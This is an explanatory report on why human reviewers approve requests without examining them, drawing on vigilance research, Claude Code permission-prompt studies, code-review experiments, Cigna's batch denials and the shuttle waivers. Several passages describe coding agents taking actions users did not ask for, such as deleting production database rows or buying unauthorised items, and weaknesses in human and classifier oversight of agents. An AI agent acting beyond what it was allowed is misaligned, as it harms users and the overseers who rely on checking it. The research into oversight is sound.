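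A waiver reviewer who has seen the software misread one table might ignore its next warning, even if that warning is about the battery and is correct. Asking reviewers how much they trust the software would not reliably reveal the problem. The students in Skitka's study underrated their automated aid, as someone averse to algorithms would, but still followed it most of the times it was wrong.

A test has to include cases where the software's advice is right as well as cases where it is wrong. If the advice is always wrong, a reviewer who rejects all of it will pass and appear careful.

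## Approving the actions of AI agents

Programmers who work with AI agents approve or refuse short written requests all day. This work is more like waiver review than like watching a gauge or searching an X-ray. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that does programming tasks largely by itself, reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Some commands can delete a database or publish a password, so the software can make the agent wait for a person's approval. The request is called a permission prompt. Approving one is like granting a small waiver, because the agent may not run the command unless the user makes an exception.

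### How an agent asks

The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in manual mode the agent asks the user to approve or reject most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes default settings under which every file write and shell command needed approval. In August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default instead. In auto mode a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

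Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the project, writes a proposal and normally edits nothing until the user approves it. The user can accept the plan or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what to change.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the load of approving an agent's actions at dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of having to click something every ten seconds. At that rate, a person would handle 450 requests, the number an FAA reviewer handles in a year, in 75 minutes.

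Many approval prompts also give the user little information about the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so even an attentive user cannot tell from that line what they are approving.

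### Why users refuse plans but not commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate for prompts as 93%.

These users are willing to push back on an occasional long proposal, so something about the short, frequent prompts probably discourages scrutiny.

The gap between rejection rates for plans and commands doesn't prove that people leave the command prompts unread, since most of those prompts, as Anthropic accepts, are probably for safe, routine commands. Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command, because a user who chooses "No, keep planning" may only prefer another design or have forgotten to mention a requirement. A 39% rejection rate is unremarkable for drafts. Plans also contain more to disagree with, so the gap may come from better information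 as much as from closer attention.

The 97% approval rate also doesn't represent all users equally, because people can turn prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands. Many of these rules cover any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. The figure therefore partly leaves out the people most tired of prompts. Their rules also remove many routine commands, so the commands they are still asked about should be somewhat riskier than average, which makes a 97% approval rate harder to defend.

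Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be chance.

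Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

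In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, a high approval rate for harmless commands need not be a concern. An experiment by Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests.

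### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it told them was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command had no effect because only the prompt's text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

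| | Testers | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Share stopped early in a session | About 17% | About the same throughout |
| Share stopped after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | About the same throughout |

With this many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The testers added little to the classifier, since they blocked just six commands that it allowed.

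The most natural explanation is that people were not reading the command. If every tester who read it refused it, only about one in seven read it. But some may have read it without understanding it, because shell commands can be hard to understand even for people who work with software. The experimenters could have distinguished between these explanations by showing testers the same command afterwards, with plenty of time, and asking whether it was dangerous.

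A bad command also could not harm the testers' own work, and refusing it would only have delayed a paid task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, so some of the approvals may have been sensible because the machine was disposable. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have made the testers more cautious, but 13.6% is probably still too low for a developer whose own production database is at risk.

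Showing each tester only one dangerous command kept testers from learning to expect danger, but it also meant the study could measure only the group's catch rate, not each tester's. A seventh of the testers might catch nearly every dangerous command and the rest almost none, or each tester might catch one in seven. The difference matters to an employer because choosing better reviewers would help a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

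It also means that the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. A tester who clicks through prompts without reading them reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who studies each one, so the testers who saw the dangerous command late may have included a larger share of careless ones. Long sessions may also have involved different work than short ones. Placing the command at random would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic's account does not mention random placement or give the number of testers behind each figure.

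The biggest gap in the data is the false-alarm rate, or how often the testers refused safe commands. Nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity without it. The next table uses the formulas from the first section to show what the 13.6% catch rate would imply under different assumptions.

| If testers refused this share of safe prompts | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | +1.8 |
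| 3% (the refusal rate in ordinary use) | 0.8 | +1.5 |
| 13.6% | 0 | +1.1 |

The testers could have been moderately able to recognise danger but very reluctant to object, or unable to recognise it at all. The criterion is high in every row.

Anthropic had earlier reported that the classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees. That figure comes from different data, so it cannot be combined with the 89%. In the same evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A planted command unrelated to the task probably doesn't cause this error, so the 89% may be too high for dangerous actions that grow out of a real request. The earlier catch rate of 83% is based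 on only 52 cases, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 92%.

Anthropic also sells the product that won this comparison, and it published the experiment to explain why it was changing the default. The lack of stakes seems the most likely of these objections to explain much of the 75-point gap.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that low stakes alone do not explain why reviewers approve unauthorised actions. In one part of the experiment, 34 people with no software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Nothing real was at stake, yet participants blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised actions and allowed 94.1%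 of the required ones. The group averages give a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a criterion of about +0.7.

Yan's participants may have done so much better because 39% of the actions were unauthorised, because each prompt described its action in plain language, or because they spent only about two and a half minutes on the decisions. The experiments also differed in their participants and in what counted as a bad action. The comparison is therefore rough, but it does show that people can do much better than 13.6% at approving an agent's actions one at a time.

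### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

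This comparison is observational. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, so the riskiest work may have stayed in manual mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm. The result is consistent with the tester experiment but adds little support to it.

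### Code that looks fine

Users must also decide whether to accept the finished code, which takes minutes rather than seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the checks did not catch. For example, a program for a club's accounts ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

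The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence that the program met every requirement for 43 misses, and gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of them (79%). In 65 of the 71 cases, they took some step beyond accepting the passing checks, such as running an example or asking the agent to check its work.

Often this extra effort could not have revealed the defect. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the refund error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The programmers produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at it and did not recognise the problem. They spent nearly twice as long on the defects they fixed as on those they missed (10.8 minutes against 5.8).

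Failed checks seemed to make the programmers more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but they regard it as suggestive. Overall, the programmers caught silent defects about equally often before and after their first visible failure in a round.

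Catch rates rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. The programmers saw the results of their first three solutions between rounds, and one said afterwards that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. Their confidence hardly changed between rounds.

This task is much more like reading a safety case than answering a permission prompt is. A waiver reviewer also receives a finished argument with a list of passed tests and has to think of the test that nobody ran. But the programmers had no more at stake than Anthropic's testers, and one of them admitted to making less effort for that reason.

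### Several causes at once

Most of the causes from earlier sections could have contributed to the testers' misses. As a session goes on, the tester has worked longer, which could produce a vigilance decrement. The tester has also seen more harmless requests in a row, as in the low-prevalence experiments, and dismissed more interruptions that turned out not to matter, as in alarm fatigue. The agent has built up a longer record of apparently good behaviour, which encourages complacency. All four factors grow with every prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% cannot show which matters most.

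Fading attention can explain only a small part of the result, though, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in earlier work.

Divided attention could also have contributed from the start. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's user has to do a job and supervise the agent at the same time. Parasuraman's simulator pilots neglected to monitor a reliable aid only when they had other tasks, so a person whose sole job was to approve commands might catch more problems, but Anthropic's experiment did not include such a person.

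Rarity does not explain well why the programmers failed to fix silent defects, because a third of their tasks contained one and another third failed visibly. Growing tiredness is also an unlikely cause, since performance improved in the second round. Misplaced trust in the passing checks, which would be an error of omission, is a better explanation. Lack of skill is another. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Like the trial with doctors, the study cannot show whether people trusted the work because it came from a machine.

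Researchers could separate some of these causes with fairly small changes to the tester experiment. They could give a randomly chosen half of the testers a break after 50 prompts. If those testers then caught more dangerous commands than the others, tiredness would be part of the cause. If not, researchers could plant dangerous commands more often for some testers than for others, to see how much rarity affects how often testers catch them.

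## Signatures inside organisations

Rested, attentive reviewers can still approve requests they have not examined if their workplace gives them too little time, hands them incomplete files or treats earlier approvals as proof of safety.

### Seventy-two seconds

A reviewer who must decide 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. At 240 words a minute, that is time to read fewer than 300 words. If a proper examination takes an hour, the reviewer can examine eight of the 400. A reviewer who examines eight at random, catches 84% of the dangerous requests among them and approves everything else will catch less than 2% of all the dangerous requests. Skimming the whole queue for suspicious files would probably work better, but at 30 seconds a file it takes three hours and 20 minutes, which leaves time for four or five full examinations.

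Refusing usually takes longer than approving, because the reviewer has to write down reasons and deal with the applicant's reply. Suppose a refusal takes half an hour. A reviewer can then refuse at most 16 requests a day, or 4% of the queue, even if approvals take no time. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 would want to refuse about 66 of the 400, which would take 33 hours. With a criterion of +1, the reviewer would refuse about 11, which would take 5.5 hours and leave about 23 seconds for each of the other files. A heavy queue therefore forces the criterion up, whatever the reviewer thinks about the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

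An employer can calculate how many reviewers it needs before hiring anyone. If 400 requests arrive each day and each needs an hour, reviewing them all takes 50 people working eight-hour days. An employer who assigns one reviewer has in effect decided that 98% of the requests will go unexamined. The obvious solution is to cap the number of requests per person, though this costs money.

### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

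The best-documented recent case of mass sign-off is at the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, drew on internal records and interviews with former staff. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that justified the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

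According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, a sixtieth of the 72 seconds in the example above. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which at the average speed would have taken about 40 hours. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Cost explains why nobody opened the files. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without question. Batch denial removed that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejected claim. A full review of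 each claim would have wiped out that saving.

Cigna disputes much of this. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes simple code-matching, used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and only after the patient has been treated. It adds that 94% of the claims checked this way are paid automatically, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

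The main complaint concerns how doctors handled the other 6%, so the 94% figure doesn't answer it. A better argument for Cigna is that the real examination took place when its experts wrote the list. If the list is right and the codes are accurate, a doctor has little to add. But then the signature is misleading, because it implies that a doctor has considered the case. One patient, himself a doctor, received a signed letter calling his $350 vitamin D test medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

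Cigna expected patients to appeal only 5% of denials, so it would hear nothing more about the other 95%, including any that were wrong. In a different Cigna process, advance approval for Medicare patients, about one in five denials were appealed and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a congressional letter reported by The Capitol Forum. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that 80% of all the denials were wrong.

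Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd, in California, let part of the case proceed, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. Some health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its process met that requirement because its doctors operated the system. Drozd replied that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly withheld benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims had not gone through the system.

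The ruling decided only whether the patients had a plausible legal claim, and no court has yet decided how carefully Cigna's doctors carried out their reviews. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, shows that the two sides were still taking testimony after Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the patients file their request to represent a wider class in late October. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

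Cigna's doctors were signing refusals, so their mistakes left people with bills, whereas mistakes in a lax safety office can let a dangerous aircraft fly. In this report's terms, a wrongly denied claim is a false alarm. But like a hurried waiver reviewer, the doctors could give one answer with a click, while the other took work. In most waiver offices, the easier answer is approval.

### Six waivers before Challenger

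More time would not have helped the senior managers who approved the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a seal failed in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Hot gas got past the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between the booster's segments.

In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, which meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle and that no backup existed. After a flight in 1985, engineers found erosion on a secondary ring, a sign that the primary one had failed. That July, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a launch constraint on all later flights. This formally barred launches while the problem remained open, but Mulloy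 then waived it for six flights in a row.

According to the hearing record of the Presidential Commission, the reasons he entered for the first of these flights were a leak check that had confirmed the position of the secondary ring and tests in which rings had survived erosion. Someone had also written on the last page that the "constraint can be lifted by project manager". The same official could therefore impose and remove the constraint without anyone else's agreement.

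NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, from the contractors at Level IV up to the head of space flight at Level I. Mulloy was at Level III, and the two officials at the levels above him did not know about the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's flight. Mulloy told the commission that everyone knew about the O-ring problem and that the review records would show it. The commission found no mention of the problem in the signed readiness certificates or anywhere else in the several inches of review paperwork, so a senior manager who read every page would not have learned about it.

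The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the rings might not seal in the cold. The company first advised against launching below 53°F, but its managers then reversed this advice, even though the engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall centre, decided not to pass the concern up to Level II. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

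### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why competent people had kept accepting the damage, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which came out on the tenth anniversary of the accident.

In her account, engineers find damage that the design did not predict and treat it as a possible danger. They study it, find an explanation, calculate a safety margin and formally accept the risk. After the shuttle flies and returns, they regard similar damage as expected, and only worse damage prompts a new study. Each accepted deviation becomes the baseline for judging the next one. Vaughan stressed that those involved were following NASA's rules, and she rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

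Some of the testimony supports her. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who argued hardest against the launch, had himself accepted some erosion as tolerable. He told the commission that certain bench tests had been "my comfort basis of continuing to fly" under normal circumstances, by which he meant conditions within the range of the existing data.

The same testimony points to a weakness in her account. The engineers recognised that the forecast cold was far outside that range, and they objected. Managers overruled them, so a gradual loss of alarm does not fully explain the final decision. Vaughan answered that the engineers could not supply the numerical proof required in NASA's technical culture. The sociologist Charles Perrow complained that she had replaced power with culture in her explanation. In his view, managers under pressure to launch used their authority, and calling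 the result a shared culture understates their responsibility.

Hindsight can also make Vaughan's sequence seem more specific to accidents than it is. Engineers often find something unexpected, study it and reasonably decide to accept it, and sociologists never write about most of those decisions. Because the sequence describes sound engineering as well as the lead-up to an accident, a reviewer cannot use it alone to identify which accepted deviations are dangerous. It is more useful to ask whether the latest approval rests on new evidence about the problem or only on nothing having gone wrong yet.

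A few safe outcomes are weak evidence of safety. If a fault destroyed the vehicle on one flight in ten, six flights in a row would still return safely 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The chance of six safe flights in a row falls below 5% only if the risk exceeds 39% per flight. The six flights under Mulloy's waivers were therefore very little evidence that the seventh was safe, though they must have reassured the people who signed for them.

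### Approvals that never expire

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003) notes that investigators examined the normalisation of deviance in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

Foam had also come off on earlier flights, and on one in late 2002 it hit a booster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the justification for launching the next flight restated earlier assessments and did not address why the foam had come loose. That flight went well, and the review for Columbia's last flight did not cover the earlier strike. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of the mission management team looked up the justification and called it "lousy" in an email.

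The board also counted NASA's standing waivers.

| Items on the shuttle's critical items list | Number |
|---|---|
| Hazards tracked | 5,396 |
| Hazards in the most serious class, which could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew | 4,222 |
| Hazards in that class with a waiver | 3,233 |
| Waivers that nobody had reviewed in ten years | More than 36% of the 3,233, or about 1,160 |

NASA granted these waivers whenever it could not redesign or replace a component, so the decision depended on whether a repair was possible rather than whether the risk was acceptable. In 1988, a committee complained that NASA's waiver decisions were subjective, lacked consistent criteria and leaned towards proving that the design was safe. Fifteen years later, only the most expert users could work the waiver section of the database.

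The raw count exaggerates the problem somewhat. A board member told Time magazine that many of the waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. After the accident, NASA reviewed the list and removed many old waivers. In *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, a shuttle manager described these as clutter and out-of-date paperwork. The same article cites a newspaper's much lower count of 1,672 waivers for critical systems, twice as many as when Challenger was lost. The two counts presumably used different definitions. The board treated the neglected waivers as a sign that NASA was not watching for changes in risk, and did not blame the accident on any one of them.

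Old waivers that each look harmless can be dangerous in combination. If each of the 3,233 waived items had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of destroying the shuttle on a given flight, the total risk would be about 3%, or one flight in 31. A reviewer who looks at one waiver at a time sees only the one-in-100,000 risk. From 2001 the shuttle programme no longer required the contractor to analyse hazards across the whole vehicle, so no one was responsible for adding up the risks.

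A waiver with no expiry date also gives later staff no occasion to notice that the facts have changed. The original reviewer may have examined the waiver carefully, but after ten years the parts are older, the vehicle has flown under new conditions and the engineer who understood the problem may have retired. The programmers in the previous section also gave approvals with no expiry date when they wrote rules that always allow certain commands. An expiry date requires the applicant to make the case again. But with a three-year limit on its 3,233 waivers, NASA would have had to renew about four every working day, and those renewals could become routine too.

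### What it costs to say no

The people at NASA best placed to object had reasons not to. Shuttle programmes paid for the safety staff who oversaw them. One official held four safety roles at different levels of the organisation, and the board found that he was expected to assess his own activities independently. Safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's analyses or argue against them in a committee where, the board wrote, the other side nearly always had more information. Managers were also trying to keep to a launch schedule for the International Space Station, after cuts in the 1990s that Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, puts at 40% of the shuttle's budget and workforce.

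During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing to see whether the foam had damaged it. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have proved it. The accident investigation board concluded that NASA had inverted the burden of proof, since in risky work the people who want to proceed should have to show that it is safe.

In this setting, a reviewer who reads everything and sees the danger may still sign. A blank form for objections does little for a reviewer who must overcome a deadline, a better-informed opponent and the budget holder who pays for the safety office. The board recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick.

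### Why a second signature may add little

In 2002 a task force suggested giving independent safety staff one of three "keys" to each launch, so that NASA, the contractor and the safety staff would all have to agree. Many organisations likewise add another signature after a mistake.

If one reviewer misses 16% of dangerous requests and a second, working independently, also misses 16%, both will miss only 2.6% (0.16 × 0.16). A third such reviewer would reduce this to 0.4%. Adding reviewers also increases false alarms, because any one of them can refuse a request. Two reviewers who each refuse 16% of safe requests will together refuse 29%.

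The multiplication fails if the second reviewer changes how the first one works, or if both are blind to the same dangers.

| Reviewers | Dangerous requests that get through |
|---|---|
| One, careful | 16% |
| Two, careful and independent | 2.6% |
| Two, independent, but each misses twice as many because the other is there | 10% |
| Two, independent, but each reads only a random half of the files | 34% |
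| Two, careful, but in 10% of dangerous requests the file omits the danger | 12% |

Two independent reviewers must each catch at least 60% of the dangerous requests to match one careful reviewer working alone. If having a colleague lowers their catch rates below that, requiring a second signature lets more dangerous requests through.

People tend to work less hard in groups, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1979 experiment, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could, wearing blindfolds and headphones so that they couldn't tell who else was shouting. Students made 82% as much noise as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% when they believed five others were. Nobody else was actually shouting, so poor coordination could not explain the drop.

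Watching for brief flashes is closer to reading a safety case than shouting is, and in the flash experiment described earlier, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors. If three waiver reviewers doubled their miss rates in the same way, from 16% to 32%, and stayed independent, they would together miss about 3% instead of 0.4%. That is eight times the rate without loafing but still far below the 16% for one person alone, so loafing of this size would make extra signatures less useful but not useless.

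Steven Karau and Kipling Williams reviewed 78 studies in 1993 and found that people loaf less when others can identify their individual contribution. A signature identifies who signed, which matters for legal responsibility, but it does not show who read the file. A second signer can also see that a colleague has approved, and may take that approval as evidence.

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, finds that nurses follow the rule inconsistently, partly because of interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. The second nurse may work out the answer alone (an independent check) or confirm an answer given by the first (a "primed" check). Both produce the same record, so a complete set of signatures does not show that anyone checked independently.

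*Opioid Room of Horrors* reports a simulation in which hospital staff had to prepare an opioid dose and spot eight planted hazards. They identified or avoided a median of six, so they were reasonably alert, but they carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other step. Some may have thought a full check pointless in a simulation, although people usually follow procedures more closely when they know someone is watching.

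It is unclear whether double-checking prevents errors on real wards. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* attributes a 30% reduction in the risk of missed doses to double-checking. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one, largely because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent. The weak results may therefore reflect checks that were not done properly.

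In a survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, reported in *Medical error in neonatal units*, units where a second nurse checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. If less checking led to more reported errors, the units with no second check should have done worst. The units that checked only high-alert drugs may have introduced those checks after suffering errors, or may have reported errors more honestly.

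Shared blind spots are probably a bigger problem for waivers than loafing. Two nurses can both look at the vial, but two waiver reviewers usually depend on the same file, written by the same applicant, and perhaps on the same software summary. Every official above Mulloy's level who signed for Challenger worked from papers that left out the O-rings, and a fifth or sixth signer using those papers would have missed the problem too. A second reviewer is more useful if they have a different source of information, such as direct contact with the engineers, and don't see the first reviewer's decision until both have decided.

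## Which remedies have been tested, and what they achieved

To judge a remedy, an employer needs to know how many more dangerous requests reviewers stop because of it, how many more safe ones they refuse, and how much time it adds. Most remedies address only one cause of missed dangerous requests, so a break, for example, does not help a reviewer who trusts the software too much.

### Breaks, workload limits and scores

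Rotation is the oldest remedy with a good result. Mackworth's observers showed no decline when two people alternated half-hour turns, though this required a second trained person, who could do other work between turns. Much shorter pauses achieve less. In the three experiments in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, all participants stopped for ten seconds after about a minute and a half of work, and nearly every group still got worse during the session.

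Regulators can instead limit how much a reviewer examines in a day. US federal rules allow the technologists who screen cervical smears to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which leaves 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories must also set a personal limit for each technologist and re-examine at least a tenth of the cases that technologists pass as normal. Because the limit applies nationwide, its effect on the number of cancers found is hard to measure. An equivalent limit for waivers would have to account for length, since a safety case can run from two sentences to 200 pages.

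The feedback experiments tested whether people stay attentive when they know how well they are doing. Students watched characters flash for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key for every zero, but not for the letter D or its mirror image. After each block of 90 characters, some students saw a score, which was their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate.

In the first experiment, 595 students worked for nine minutes. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations among students who saw no scores and hardly changed among those who did. Part of this difference came from a jump in performance right after the first score. From the second block onwards, both groups declined, but the students with scores declined about half as much. In a second experiment, 99 students worked for 18 minutes, and sensitivity again declined less with scores (0.40 against 1.09). Scores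 did not increase false alarms in either experiment.

The third experiment, with 281 students at the University of Notre Dame, found no benefit from feedback. The researchers looked for a reason afterwards and noticed that these students scored much higher on reasoning tests than those in the first experiment, and that high scorers gained little from feedback. They suggest that high scorers already keep track of their own performance. This explanation is tentative because the researchers had also changed universities between experiments.

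Expert reviewers may gain little from scores, like the Notre Dame students. But scores could be more useful in a safety office than in the third experiment, because a reviewer who approves a dangerous flight usually has no way of noticing the mistake, however able they are, while a student who presses the wrong key often senses it.

### Making danger less rare

In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe's group tested seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more rare targets. In that experiment, described by Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, volunteers searched 1,000 X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without being told whether their answers were right. The researchers interrupted this task with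 ten bursts of 40 images in which half the images contained a target and volunteers received feedback on their answers.

With the bursts, volunteers no longer missed rare targets at a higher rate than common ones. But they raised more false alarms and their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly lowered their criterion for reporting a target. The bursts increased the number of images by 40%, and their effect wears off within a few dozen cases. Later studies of newly trained baggage screeners and of cervical-cancer screeners found that bursts also improved sensitivity.

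In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 probe trials, which always contained a T and gave feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, probably because a T is hard to mistake for an L. In the blocks with probes or bursts, students took about 8% longer to report that they had found no T.

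The benefit depended heavily on what the probes contained. When students searched for both Ts and Os but every probe contained the same letter, they became no better at finding the other letter. In a later experiment, one letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. Students found 78.9% of the letter that was more common in the probes, compared with 70.5% without probes. They found 69.9% of the less common letter, compared with 66.9% without probes, a difference that could have been due to chance.

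Eye tracking suggested why. Students did not inspect more items when there were probes, but they looked first at items resembling the letter that appeared most often in the probes. If an office seeded its queue only with battery failures, reviewers might similarly check the battery section first and be no better at catching a false maintenance record. Probes need not match the rare target exactly, though. In the 2007 study, frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun.

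Chen and Howe tested whether extra targets could replace a second reader. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In Chen and Howe's alternative, one reader examined each image and used the time saved for catch trials, which are test images that always contain a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. A reviewer then checked the images the reader had marked, and a second reviewer checked any that the first reviewer had rejected.

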